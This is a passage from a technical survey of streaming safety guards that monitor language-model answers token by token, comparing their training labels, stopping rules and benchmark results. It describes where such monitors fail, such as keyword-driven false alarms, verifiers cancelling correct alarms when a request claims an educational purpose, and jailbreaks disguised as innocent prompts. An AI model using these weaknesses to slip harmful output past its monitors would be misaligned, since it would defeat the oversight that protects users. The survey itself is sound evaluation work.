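Most continuations from "slash" are harmful, but the answer has not yet recommended anything at that point. The check by the larger model keeps the boundary from being placed there. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the check also helps because some language models tend to produce harmful continuations whatever the prefix is, which would lead the rollout test to mark a harmless token as unsafe.

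FineHarm's method would label the same answer differently. A language model would mark the middle sentence as harmful, so "fails", "slash" and "tires" would be labeled harmful and "his" harmless. "Good luck!" would be marked harmless, along with its words. SCM therefore learns which words belong to harmful sentences, while Qwen3Guard-Stream learns whether the answer has become unsafe by a given word. FineHarm's labels also depend on later words. "Fails" counts as harmful only because of the words after it, which aren't available to SCM when it scores "fails". Training on such labels therefore rewards SCM for guessing that a sentence is harmful before the harmful part appears.

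The rollout method could take up to 6,000 continuations to label a 300-token answer with 20 rollouts per prefix, though developers do this only once, before training. The method also depends on the full-response Qwen3Guard, which classifies every rollout. If it fails to detect some kind of harm, few rollouts will count as unsafe, and the streaming guard will have no boundary to learn from.

### Debouncing

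Qwen3Guard-Stream stops an answer only after it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe, so a single odd result in a harmless passage doesn't interrupt the answer. The Qwen team calls this debouncing, an electronics term for ignoring the brief flicker in a signal when someone presses a switch. The guard then reports the second token's harm category as the category for the whole answer.

With debouncing, the guard flags an answer only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. It flags the sequence safe, unsafe, unsafe at the third token, but it doesn't flag safe, unsafe, safe, safe. When the guard works correctly, debouncing adds one token of delay, because every token after the first unsafe one is also labeled unsafe in the training data, so the next verdict should be unsafe too.

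Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of waiting for two harmful verdicts in a row would suit SCM badly. In "slash his tires", FineHarm labels "his" as harmless, so a perfectly trained SCM would not give two harmful verdicts in a row. A running count can still reach its threshold when harmless words separate the harmful ones. On harmless text, four isolated false alarms would make SCM stop an answer at k = 4 but would not trigger Qwen3Guard-Stream. Two adjacent false alarms would trigger only Qwen3Guard-Stream.

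### What streaming costs in accuracy

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the streaming guard with the full-response version on seven English prompt sets and seven English answer sets. The averages below use the better of the strict-mode and loose-mode scores for each set.

| Parameters | Prompts, full-response | Prompts, streaming | Answers, full-response | Answers, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
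| 0.6 billion | 88.1 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 billion | 89.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8 billion | 90.0 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 81.1 |

At 8 billion parameters, the streaming guard scored 1.7 points lower than the full-response version on prompts and 2.8 points lower on answers. The Qwen team attributes the gap to the streaming guard's limited view of the text, but this can't explain the gap on prompts, which both versions read in full before judging. Another possible cause is that the full-response version writes its verdict as text after reading detailed instructions, while the streaming version has only its classification heads. The largest streaming guard also scored slightly below the 4-billion-parameter one on both averages, so an operator gains little in English from the extra size.

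The losses varied a good deal between test sets. On answers, the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard lost only 0.4 points on the set with reasoning traces and 0.7 on BeaverTails, a large set of harmful and harmless answers. It lost 5.9 points on SafeRLHF, a set made for safety training, and 4.8 on XSTest. On prompts, nearly half the total loss came from Aegis.

The Qwen team puts the average drop at about two points. This holds for the larger models, but the smallest model's score on a multilingual set of prompts fell 10.4 points, from 74.8 to 64.4. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* warns that the streaming guard may make more mistakes in languages with little training data and on text unlike its training examples.

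### Do token labels teach guards to react to keywords?

*NExT-Guard* argues that training on token labels leads to severe overfitting, in which the guard learns to react to isolated words instead of what the passage means, and gives the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream as an example. A guard with this fault might stop an explanation of how to kill a Python process at the word "kill". The paper promotes a guard that needs no token labels, so its argument may be biased, but the way developers build their training data gives some reason to take it seriously.

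FineHarm labels ordinary nouns and verbs as harmful whenever they occur in a harmful sentence. A word such as "money" will be labeled harmful in some sentences and harmless in others, so a guard has to use context to predict the labels well. But it can still learn to flag words that occur mostly in harmful sentences, regardless of context. Harmless answers about dangerous subjects would best discourage this, but the team's filter probably removed many of them.

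*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team generated prompts for its full-response guard, whose verdicts later helped decide the streaming guard's token labels. The team generated some prompts from lists of keywords for each type of harm. It also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat "make" as a danger sign. But a guard can tell these two prompts apart by the noun alone, so it learns that "make" is harmless without learning that a question about a bomb can be harmless too.

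*NExT-Guard* tests the claim by comparing when guards stop. Annotators marked the explicitly harmful tokens in 300 answers, selected because the unsafe passage was easy to find. SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to stop well before the first marked token, while NExT-Guard's stops followed the human marks closely. The paper concludes that SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream react to keywords.

A guard that reacts to keywords would be expected to stop early, but early stops could have other causes. SCM is trained on labels that favor firing near the start of a harmful sentence, before the harm is explicit. A guard might also correctly infer from the prompt and the opening words where an answer is going. Since all 300 answers contain unsafe passages, none of these stops was a false alarm on a harmless answer, and the comparison can't separate a lucky reaction to a word from a good prediction. Choosing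 answers with obvious unsafe passages also favors a guard that responds to explicit content. In the Qwen team's own timing test, most of the guard's first flags fell within the sentence where people had marked the start of the harm.

*NExT-Guard* also shows individual answers that Qwen3Guard-Stream flags too soon and the paper's own guard does not. These are better evidence because they show the fault occurring. But the team chose them, so the examples can't show how common the fault is.

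The paper's accuracy figures also give little support to its claim that token labels cause severe overfitting. NExT-Guard has an average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of answers, against 75.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. The whole difference comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 61.7. On the other two sets together, Qwen3Guard-Stream was slightly ahead. If token labels generally caused severe overfitting, the loss should appear on more than one set. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard, which doesn't learn from token labels, also scored only 63.2 on SafeRLHF.

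NExT-Guard relies on keywords to some extent. To find useful features inside a model, it takes each feature's highest value anywhere in a text, on the grounds that "safety risks are often triggered by specific keywords or short phrases". It stops an answer as soon as one token's score passes a threshold, so a guard that does without token labels can still react to single words.

Li and colleagues looked at which words led SCM to stop. Most were verbs and nouns, as expected, since the labels mark only content words as harmful. Before the stopping point, SCM also responded to conjunctions. In one answer, it responded to a "However" between a statement that poaching is illegal and a guide to doing it. Because the labels never mark conjunctions as harmful, this suggests that SCM had learned something about how such answers develop, although one example is weak evidence.

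A better test is to run a guard on harmless answers full of alarming words and count the false alarms. XSTest comes close to this. Yu and colleagues, who were presenting a rival guard and had no reason to favor Qwen3Guard-Stream, report a false-positive rate of 3.80% for its 8-billion-parameter version on XSTest. A guard that reacted mainly to keywords would have done far worse. Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 4.8 F1 points lower on XSTest than the full-response version, and keyword reactions may explain part of that gap, but the objection in *NExT-Guard* is too strong for this guard. The objection remains open for SCM, because the high scores that Li and colleagues report come from a test set with few answers that would reveal keyword reactions.

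## How can a guard judge an answer it has only partly seen?

The opening words of an answer often fit both a harmful ending and a harmless one. Wang and colleagues give the example of "how to overdose", which a guard may block at the last word even if the answer goes on to explain how to prevent an overdose. Developers have tried three solutions that use only the text. StreamGuard, which the Japanese company SB Intuitions published in April 2026, estimates how likely the answer is to turn harmful. FreoStream and SentGuard followed in June. FreoStream runs a second check on each alarm, and SentGuard waits for the end of a sentence before judging.

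### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to find the harm onset, the point at which an answer first becomes unsafe. StreamGuard learns a different quantity, which Kavumba and colleagues call the value of a prefix:

V*(x, y₁ … yₜ) = E[O(x, y₁ … yₜ, rest)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ … yₜ is the prefix, and "rest" is one possible continuation. O is a judge's score for the completed answer, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and E is the average over all continuations, weighted by how likely each one is. Nobody can go through every continuation, so the team samples M of them and averages the scores:

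v̂ₜ = (1/M) × Σ O(x, y₁ … yₜ, restₘ)

The main version uses 16 rollouts (M = 16), four from each of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The full-response Qwen3Guard is the judge.

The table applies this to the earlier answer about the noisy neighbor, "Talk to him first. If that fails, slash his tires." The numbers are invented. Each model's column shows how many of its four rollouts the judge scored 1, and the rest scored 0.

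| The prefix ends with | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | StreamGuard's target | Qwen3Guard-Stream's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Talk to him first." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/16 ≈ 0.06 | Safe |
| "If that fails," | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4/16 = 0.25 | Safe |
| "slash" | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14/16 ≈ 0.88 | Safe |
| "tires" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16/16 = 1.00 | Unsafe |

The two methods differ most at "slash". Qwen3Guard-Stream's label stays safe until the answer contains a harmful recommendation. StreamGuard's target is high as soon as most continuations are harmful, but it is still low at "Talk to him first", even though the finished answer was harmful. A simpler method would give every prefix the label of the finished answer, but Kavumba and colleagues point out that this would mark openings such as "The" and "I" as unsafe.

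StreamGuard is a language model with one added output layer, which gives a risk score V between 0 and 1 at every token. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the score and the target v:

L = −[v log V + (1 − v) log(1 − V)]

The team averages this loss over the labeled tokens of each answer and then over answers. At "slash", where v is 0.875, a score of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.44, and a score of 0.875 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.38. The last token's target is instead the dataset's own label for the finished answer. In use, StreamGuard flags a token if the score is above 0.5 and stops the answer after two flagged tokens in a row, a rule it borrows from Qwen3Guard-Stream. A perfectly trained StreamGuard would therefore stop the example at "his", before the answer says what to slash.

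### Is forecasting better than finding the harm onset?

The 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 88.2 on seven sets of prompts, compared with 86.7 for Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size in strict mode. On six sets of answers, which both guards processed token by token, StreamGuard averaged 81.9 and Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 80.4.

Kavumba and colleagues credit forecasting for StreamGuard's 1.5-point lead on answers, but StreamGuard has the same lead on prompts, which are complete when the guard reads them and so leave nothing to forecast. Something else must explain most of the lead on prompts, perhaps the underlying Llama model or the training data, which included the training portions of four of the test sets. The same cause could explain the lead on answers. Settling this would require training one model twice on the same answers, once with forecast targets and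 once with onset labels, which the paper does not do.

StreamGuard's lead on answers also varies by benchmark. It led by 4.6 points on SafeRLHF but trailed by 1.7 on HarmBench, and without SafeRLHF its average lead shrinks to 0.8 points. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 81.0, slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter version.

A test of whether the targets transfer to other models is a little closer to a fair comparison. The team built the targets with Llama 3's tokens, then converted each prefix to plain text and used the same targets to train Gemma and Qwen models. The table gives average F1 for the small guards.

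| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 0.6 billion | 84.7 | 78.8 |
| StreamGuard on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| StreamGuard on Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 85.8 | 80.1 |
| StreamGuard on Llama 3 | 1 billion | 86.4 | 80.2 |
| StreamGuard on Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| StreamGuard on Gemma 3 | 0.3 billion | 79.9 | 75.3 |

The first two guards are Qwen3 models of the same size. StreamGuard scored 0.6 points higher than the other on answers and 2.4 points lower on prompts. This suggests that the benefit of forecasting is small, although this isn't a controlled test either, because their training data differ.

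The transfer works, since the Gemma version with 1 billion parameters beat the Llama original on answers. Kavumba and colleagues present the transfer as an advantage over onset labels, which record a position in one model's tokens. The advantage is modest, because a developer could just as easily convert an onset label's position into a position in the text.

### Rollouts, averages and label density

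Kavumba and colleagues then varied how they built the targets for the 8-billion-parameter guard. The last column of the table gives the share of harmless XSTest answers that each version stopped.

| Change from the main version | Average F1 on answers | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean of 16 rollouts from four models) | 81.9 | 4.5% |
| 32 rollouts from two models | 81.1 | 4.3% |
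| Rollouts from Llama 3 8B only | 80.9 | 5.2% |
| Rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B only | 80.4 | 4.4% |
| Median of the rollout scores | 81.2 | 4.8% |
| Highest rollout score | 79.0 | 6.8% |
| Lowest rollout score | 80.9 | 4.1% |

The choice of rollout models matters about as much as the choice between StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream. When all the rollouts come from Qwen2.5 7B, StreamGuard's average falls to 80.4, the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream's. Using more models seems to help more than using more rollouts, since 16 rollouts from four models did better than 32 from two. The team attributes this to the models' different biases. A model that refuses too readily makes dangerous prefixes look safe, while one that produces harmful text after almost any opening makes ordinary prefixes look dangerous.

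Labeling fewer tokens barely changed the average score. The main version has a target for each of the first 64 tokens and for every token or every second token after that. A version with targets only for the first token and every eighth one afterward also averaged 81.9. For a 300-token answer, this sparser version needs about 600 rollouts, compared with about 4,800 if every token has a target. A version with a target at every fourth token scored 81.1, lower than the sparser one, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly chance. The team appears to have trained each version only once, so gaps of under a point in either table are weak evidence.

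### Does forecasting punish harmless text?

StreamGuard can stop an answer that contains nothing harmful so far. Kavumba and colleagues intend this, and give "To build a bomb, first you must" as an example of a prefix that should score high. How serious a drawback this is depends on how often such answers would have ended harmlessly. If StreamGuard's scores were perfectly calibrated, up to half of the answers it stopped just above its 0.5 threshold would have been harmless. A higher threshold would stop fewer harmless answers but catch harm later.

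The team's test on harmless XSTest answers gives the objection little support. The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard stopped 4.5% of them, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. Results for smaller models were mixed. The 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard stopped more than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard (6.0% against 4.9%), while the 1-billion-parameter StreamGuard stopped fewer than the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen guard (6.3% against 7.1%). Forecasting did raise false alarms when the team used the highest rollout score as the target, because one harmful continuation in 16 was then enough to mark a prefix as harmful. Averaging the scores avoids most of this problem.

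A forecaster may be more likely to misjudge answers that start as if to comply with a dangerous request, then turn to safety advice, than answers to XSTest prompts. Kavumba and colleagues sampled rollouts only for unsafe prompts, since all the harmful answers in their training data follow such prompts. Answers to safe prompts presumably have a target of zero throughout, which would train StreamGuard to predict little harm whenever the prompt looks harmless. This shortcut could make XSTest easier, but it could also make StreamGuard slow to react to a jailbreak disguised as an innocent request. The paper gives no separate false-positive rate for answers that turn from apparent compliance to safety advice.

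The forecast also partly reflects the behavior of models other than the one being guarded. Its targets come from Llama and Qwen models, but the guarded model may refuse much more or less often. StreamGuard reads only text, so it can't detect this difference.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to give the guard that information. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. ProbGuard reads the 50 most likely candidates and their probabilities, rather than only the chosen token. Suppose two models both begin an answer with "Sure", but one gave "Sorry" a probability of 45% and the other 1%. StreamGuard would receive identical prefixes, while ProbGuard would also receive the probabilities showing that one model had nearly refused.

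To make this work across models, ProbGuard turns each candidate token j into text and then into a vector eⱼ from its own vocabulary. It adds these vectors together, weighted by their probabilities pⱼ:

z = Σ pⱼ eⱼ

The guard takes as input the prompt and one such vector z for each step. Its target is again the share of 16 rollouts that a judge labels unsafe, and its loss has the same form as StreamGuard's. Unlike Kavumba and colleagues, Huang and colleagues continue each prefix with the same model that wrote it, so the target reflects that model's behavior. They trained the guard on prefixes of only 5 to 15 tokens, so it forecasts from the opening of an answer.

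A guard is well calibrated if the risk it predicts is close to the share of rollouts that turn out unsafe. The main measure of calibration in these tests was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two. With Qwen3-8B as the protected model and prompts from one safety dataset, ProbGuard scored 0.014 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 0.115, which correspond to typical errors of about 12 and 34 percentage points.

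This comparison heavily favors ProbGuard, which trained on the quantity that the test measures. Qwen3Guard-Stream learned to call a prefix safe until harm appears, so it should give a low score to a harmless opening even if every continuation is harmful, and the test counts that as an error. The comparison covers 13 methods but omits StreamGuard, the obvious rival. The result shows that a model's early probabilities help predict whether its answer will become harmful, but it doesn't show that ProbGuard is the better guard.

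The model card for the three released versions of *ProbGuard* warns that the guard works only if the protected model exposes these probabilities. It also recommends adding a check of the whole response in high-risk uses.

### FreoStream's second check

FreoStream starts from the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, with 0.6 billion parameters, and leaves it to judge every token. When that guard calls a token unsafe, the system doesn't block the answer at once. It starts a verifier, a copy of the same small model with an adapter (a set of extra weights), which writes out three things:

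1. a summary of what the rest of the answer will probably say
2. an argument about whether the prefix and the predicted rest are safe together
3. a verdict, safe or unsafe.

The protected model keeps writing in the meantime, and the system blocks the answer only if the verifier also decides that it is unsafe.

StreamGuard has to reduce its forecast to a single number, while FreoStream's verifier can generate up to 1,024 tokens before its decision. Running the verifier at every token would be far too slow, but it runs only after an alarm.

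Wang and colleagues trained the verifier to tell false alarms from real ones, using 6,240 answers that a larger Qwen3Guard-Stream model had flagged. About 47% came from sources the team counted as safe, mostly replies to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The rest were harmful answers, mostly produced by jailbreaks. The team cut each answer off where the guard had flagged it, had GPT-4o summarize the likely continuation, and discarded summaries that didn't match what the answer went on to say.

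The blocking rule has a simple logical consequence:

block = (token guard says unsafe) and (verifier says unsafe)

FreoStream's verifier can cancel an alarm from the token guard but can't raise one, so adding it can reduce over-refusal but can't catch a jailbreak that the token guard missed. The attack success rate stays the same at best, and it rises each time the verifier cancels a correct alarm. In the team's tests with GPT-4o as the protected model, the verifier cut over-refusal from 28.71% to 7.20% and raised the attack success rate by half a percentage point.

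An example from Wang and colleagues shows how a verifier might cancel a correct alarm. A user asked for a step-by-step guide to constructing a hypothetical fraud scenario for educational purposes. The token guard raised an alarm, and the verifier canceled it because the stated purpose was educational. The team counts the cancellation as a success, and it may well be one, but jailbreak writers often claim an educational purpose too.

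Any improvement against jailbreaks must therefore come from FreoStream's other module, which retrains the token guard. It uses two kinds of training example: answers with a safety label on each token, and the verifier's examples of prediction and reasoning. Each gives a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change the guard's weights to reduce its errors. Call the gradient from the token labels s and the one from the reasoning examples r. Wang and colleagues worry that r also contains changes that only help with prediction or general reasoning, so they keep just the part of r that points along s:

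c = (r · s) / (‖s‖² + ε)

aligned part = c s

remainder = r − c s

The dot product r · s measures how much the two gradients agree, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The team updates the token guard with s + λ₁ c s, where λ₁ = 1, and sends the remainder to the verifier's adapter.

If a guard has only two weights, with s = (3, 4) and r = (2, 1), and we ignore ε, then r · s = 10 and ‖s‖² = 25, so c = 0.4. The aligned part of r is (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). The update is (4.2, 5.6), which is 1.4 times s.

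The same holds in general, because s + λ₁ c s = (1 + λ₁ c) s. The token labels set the direction of the update, and the reasoning examples change only its size, making it larger when the two gradients agree and smaller when they conflict. So it seems too generous to describe this module as a way to pass safety knowledge from reasoning to the token guard. The guard learns from the token labels, and the reasoning examples only affect how much weight each batch of those labels receives.

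Much of the benefit may come from extra training on answers to jailbreaks. The team's test of the module can't rule this out. Without the module, the attack success rate was 17.10%, almost the same as the original Qwen3Guard-Stream's 17.18%, which suggests that the team removed all of the token guard's extra training along with the projection. Wang and colleagues report that larger and smaller values of λ₁ gave worse results, which is some evidence that the weighting helps. Ordinary training on the token labels alone would be a better comparison.

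### SentGuard's completed sentences

SentGuard waits for each sentence to end and then judges the text so far, without forecasting or reconsidering. Its "sentences" can be shorter than real ones, because the software that builds its training prefixes cuts the text at every comma, period, question mark and exclamation mark, even in abbreviations and decimal numbers. Yu and colleagues count 16 pieces in an average answer of 160 tokens, or about ten tokens each. For example, "If that fails," would be a complete piece, although its meaning depends on what follows.

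SentGuard's training data, StreamSafe, contains about 8,900 full conversations and 52,600 partial ones. Some conversations come from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. For the others, the team generated potentially harmful requests and had language models write both a safe and an unsafe answer to each, so SentGuard can't do well on them by judging the request alone. Each unsafe answer has a mark on the first sentence that shows clear harm, and the team makes partial conversations by cutting the answer off at points around that sentence.

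Suppose an answer has 12 pieces and the sixth is the first harmful one. SentGuard's training data would include the prefix that ends at piece 5 and one shorter prefix, both labeled safe. It would also include the prefixes that end at pieces 6, 7 and 8 and the whole answer, all labeled unsafe. If all 12 pieces were harmless, the data would include the whole answer and one prefix from the first half, both labeled safe. SentGuard therefore learns to find where the harm begins, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does, but to the nearest sentence instead of the nearest token.

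Training runs from coarse to fine. SentGuard first learns to judge full conversations, and then trains on full and partial ones together, with the loss

L = L_full + λ L_sent

Both parts of the loss, L_full for complete answers and L_sent for prefixes, measure how well SentGuard reproduces the correct annotation. This annotation gives a verdict, then the type of response, the level of risk and any harm categories. Yu and colleagues set λ to 4, so prefixes count four times as much as complete answers.

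The next table gives F1 on finished answers for SentGuard, two larger full-response guards, and GPT-5.5, which received instructions but no training for the task.

| Test set | SentGuard (4 billion) | Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | WildGuard (7 billion) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 81.8 |
| SafeRLHF | 92.5 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| XSTest | 91.2 | 92.3 | 94.7 | 88.0 |
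| WildGuardTest | 80.0 | 77.2 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| StreamSafe | 98.7 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| Average | 88.7 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| Average without StreamSafe | 86.2 | 86.8 | 86.5 | 83.7 |

SentGuard's narrow first place depends on StreamSafe, whose test answers come from the same process as the training data. Without that set, SentGuard falls slightly behind both rival guards. That is a respectable result for a model about half their size, and it shows that training on prefixes did little harm to SentGuard's judgment of finished answers.

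SentGuard's lead is much larger on partial answers. Averaged over the five sets, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged about 70%. To measure how much training on prefixes helped, Yu and colleagues also trained a version on full conversations only. That version flagged 61.27% of unsafe answers within two sentences on WildGuardTest, compared with 88.73% for the complete SentGuard. On StreamSafe, the figures were 66.92% and 89.75%.

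Yu and colleagues argue that prefix training did more than make the guard quicker to raise an alarm, because the gains continue at later sentences. That doesn't follow, since a guard that had only become more suspicious would also catch more at every stage. The comparison doesn't include false-positive rates for the two versions, which would help separate these explanations.

The underlying model made almost no difference on StreamSafe, where F1 on finished answers stayed between 98.6 and 98.9 for Qwen models from 3 to 30 billion parameters. The team concludes that the training data matters more than the model. Scores this high could also mean that StreamSafe's finished answers are too easy to classify to show differences between the models.

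SentGuard may also be forecasting, although its labels don't require it to. It flagged 83.45% of the unsafe WildGuardTest answers at the first piece of text, compared with 33.80% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. SentGuard reads the user's request as well as the answer, and it may have learned that a dangerous request followed by a willing opening usually leads to a harmful answer, which is the same inference that StreamGuard makes from its rollouts. In the strict mode used for these tests, an "uncertain" verdict is enough to stop an answer. Another possible explanation is that most of those answers do become harmful within about ten tokens.

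## How do guards that read the model's internal states work?

StreamGuard, FreoStream and SentGuard each run a second language model to read text that the protected model has already processed. A native guard reuses the hidden states from that processing.

The hidden state hₜ at token t depends only on the prompt and the answer up to t. Each hidden state therefore describes one prefix, and a single pass over an answer gives a score for every prefix. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes about the simplest classifier of this kind:

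pₜ = softmax(W hₜ + b)

Here W is a table of 2 × 1,024 learned numbers and b contains two more, so the classifier has only 2,050 parameters. HaloGuard is an external guard because hₜ comes from its own 0.8-billion-parameter language model.

A model computes the same hidden states for the same tokens whether it writes or reads them. A native guard, which uses those states, therefore has no information that a copy of the protected model couldn't get by reading the conversation. Its advantage is that the operator doesn't have to run that copy, and the protected model is often much larger than any separate guard the operator could afford to run.

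A native guard needs access to the model's internals and must be fitted to that particular model. Hidden states may differ in length between models, and even when the lengths match, the 500th number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the 500th number in another's.

### A classifier on the final layer

In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) attached a classifier to the protected model's final layer, beside the output layer that picks the next token. The classifier has three layers and 92 million parameters, about 99% fewer than Llama Guard. The team trained it on both sentence-level and token-level labels, using a method they call label disambiguation. *ShieldHead* reports the best results of its time on XSTest and SafeRLHF, at about 300 times the speed of guards that are full language models.

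ShieldHead scores each token from a single vector, the model's final hidden state. *Kelp* argues that this state serves mainly to predict the next word, so superficial wording or a safe closing remark can dominate it. When the Kelp team ran ShieldHead on answers to WildGuard's prompts, its F1 was 58.5 if only the last token's score counted, but 33.1 if any flagged token was enough to stop the answer. These figures come from the developers of a competing guard, but they show why a guard that acts on every token needs steady scores throughout the answer as well as an accurate score at the end.

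### Following risk over time

Kelp comes from AAIG, the Alibaba group that later built PGuard. It has 20 million parameters and keeps a memory, a vector s that it updates at every token:

s′ₜ = (1 − z) sₜ₋₁ + z ŝₜ

The vector ŝₜ is a proposed new memory, which Kelp computes from the current hidden state and part of the old memory. Kelp also computes a gate z, between 0 and 1, for each token. If z is 0.9, the proposal replaces most of the old memory, and if z is 0.05, the memory hardly changes. In the full system z is a vector, so some parts of the memory can change faster than others. Kelp starts the memory from a summary of the prompt.

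Kelp then pushes the memory slightly further in the direction it has just moved, which is meant to anticipate rising risk:

sₜ = s′ₜ + Δ(s′ₜ − sₜ₋₁)

In use, Δ is 1/2048, which lengthens each step by about 0.05%. This is too small to help Kelp much with forecasting, so any such ability probably comes from the rest of the network.

The team had only one label per answer, so it needed a rule for training the scores in between. The first ten tokens of every answer get a harmless label, and the last ten get the label of the whole answer. For the tokens between them, training penalizes changes from one token to the next and any fall in the risk score. (The printed formula for falls appears to have its sign reversed, since it would penalize rises.)

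These penalties make the scores steadier, but they don't train Kelp to locate where the harm starts. If the score climbs from 0 to 1 without falling, the total change is 1 and the penalty for falls is 0, whether the climb happens at token 20 or token 200. Kelp has to learn the location from patterns across many answers.

On WildGuard's prompts, the memory and the training rule helped much only when combined. Streaming F1 here treats an answer as flagged if any one of its tokens is flagged. A plain classifier scored 49.8. Adding only the memory raised this to 50.9, and adding only the training rule lowered it to 41.2, but Kelp, which uses both, scored 83.3. On S-Eval, another set of safety prompts, the memory alone produced most of the gain, raising the score from 78.4 to 90.1, and the full system scored 92.5.

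The Kelp team also criticized earlier tests of native guards because the answers usually came from other models, so the "protected" model only read them. The team had the protected models write their own answers and used another language model, Kimi-K2, as the main labeler. This produced 268,000 labeled pairs of prompts and answers. The team counts ten protected models, but one appears in both the text and image groups, so there are nine. Across the five text models, Kelp's streaming F1 ranged from 77.0 to 83.3 on WildGuard's prompts and from 90.3 to 95.9 on S-Eval.

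With Qwen3-8B as the protected model, Kelp scored 19.8 points higher than ShieldGemma, a large external guard, on WildGuard's prompts. This lead is hard to interpret because Kelp had trained on data from the same source. RoBERTa, a small text model that also needs training for the task, scored only 6.7 points lower than Kelp without access to hidden states. That smaller gap is probably a better guide to what Kelp's design adds.

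### Estimating where harm begins

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, also start from one label per answer, but they use the guard's own scores to estimate the harm onset. Training makes five passes through the data. In the first pass, every token of a harmful answer has a harmful label. Before each later pass, the team builds new targets for the harmful answers:

1. Take each token's score from the previous pass and keep only the increases from one token to the next.
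2. Divide each increase by their total, so that the shares add up to 1.
3. Add up the shares from the start of the answer, which gives a profile c that climbs to 1.
4. Set the token's target to β + (1 − β)c.

The constant β is 1 in the first pass, then 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0 in the next four, so the targets shift gradually from the answer's label to the guard's estimate. The next table shows an example with an invented harmful answer of five tokens.

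| Token | Score in the previous pass | Share of the increase | Profile c | Target, β = 0.5 | Target, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The largest rise is at token 4, so the final targets place most of the onset there. Every token in a harmless answer keeps a target of 0.

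This procedure accounts for most of ADTGuard's advantage over a simpler design. On S-Eval's prompts, training with harmful labels on every token gave a streaming F1 of 87.68, with 137 false alarms and 10 missed harmful answers. Training with the gradual targets raised F1 to 93.57 and cut false alarms to 38, but missed harmful answers rose to 31.

The procedure can also reinforce a mistake. If the guard reacts to a harmless word in the first pass, the next targets will place part of the onset at that word. F1 on whole answers wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't measure where in an answer the guard fired.

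ADTGuard's other new part is a router, which uses the prompt and the answer so far to pick four of the protected model's layers to read at each token. A memory then combines the evidence across layers and tokens. The protected model still runs all its layers, so the router reduces only the guard's computation. When Wei and colleagues added the router alone to a plain classifier, streaming F1 rose from 86.05 to 86.09. In the complete system, reading four layers instead of one raised it from 91.87 to 93.57. Reading several layers seems to help, but there is little evidence that changing them at every token does.

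The complete ADTGuard has about 15.6 million trainable parameters. Wei and colleagues compared it with Kelp and SIREN, a native guard that combines safety-related neurons from several layers, on three protected models and five datasets. ADTGuard had the best streaming F1 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. But they trained a separate ADTGuard for each combination, whereas an operator needs one guard for all kinds of request. They also used base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. Three of the datasets contain ready-made answers from other models, so these tests have the weakness that the Kelp team described.

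### Guards without a trained classifier

NExT-Guard and TrajGuard avoid training a harm classifier. NExT-Guard uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Researchers use these networks because individual features often correspond to recognizable ideas, such as violence or private information.

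To find the useful features, the *NExT-Guard* team runs labeled safe and unsafe conversations through the model and records each feature's highest value in each conversation. Feature j then gets the score

sⱼ = (mean in unsafe − mean in safe) / (standard deviation in unsafe + standard deviation in safe)

Suppose one feature averages 2.0 in unsafe conversations and 0.4 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.2. Its score is 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. Another averages 3.0 and 0.5, but its standard deviations are 4.0 and 1.0, so its score is only 2.5 / 5.0 = 0.5. Features that reliably separate the two groups therefore tend to score higher than those that sometimes react very strongly. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. At each token, it multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds up the results, and stops the answer if the sum passes a threshold.

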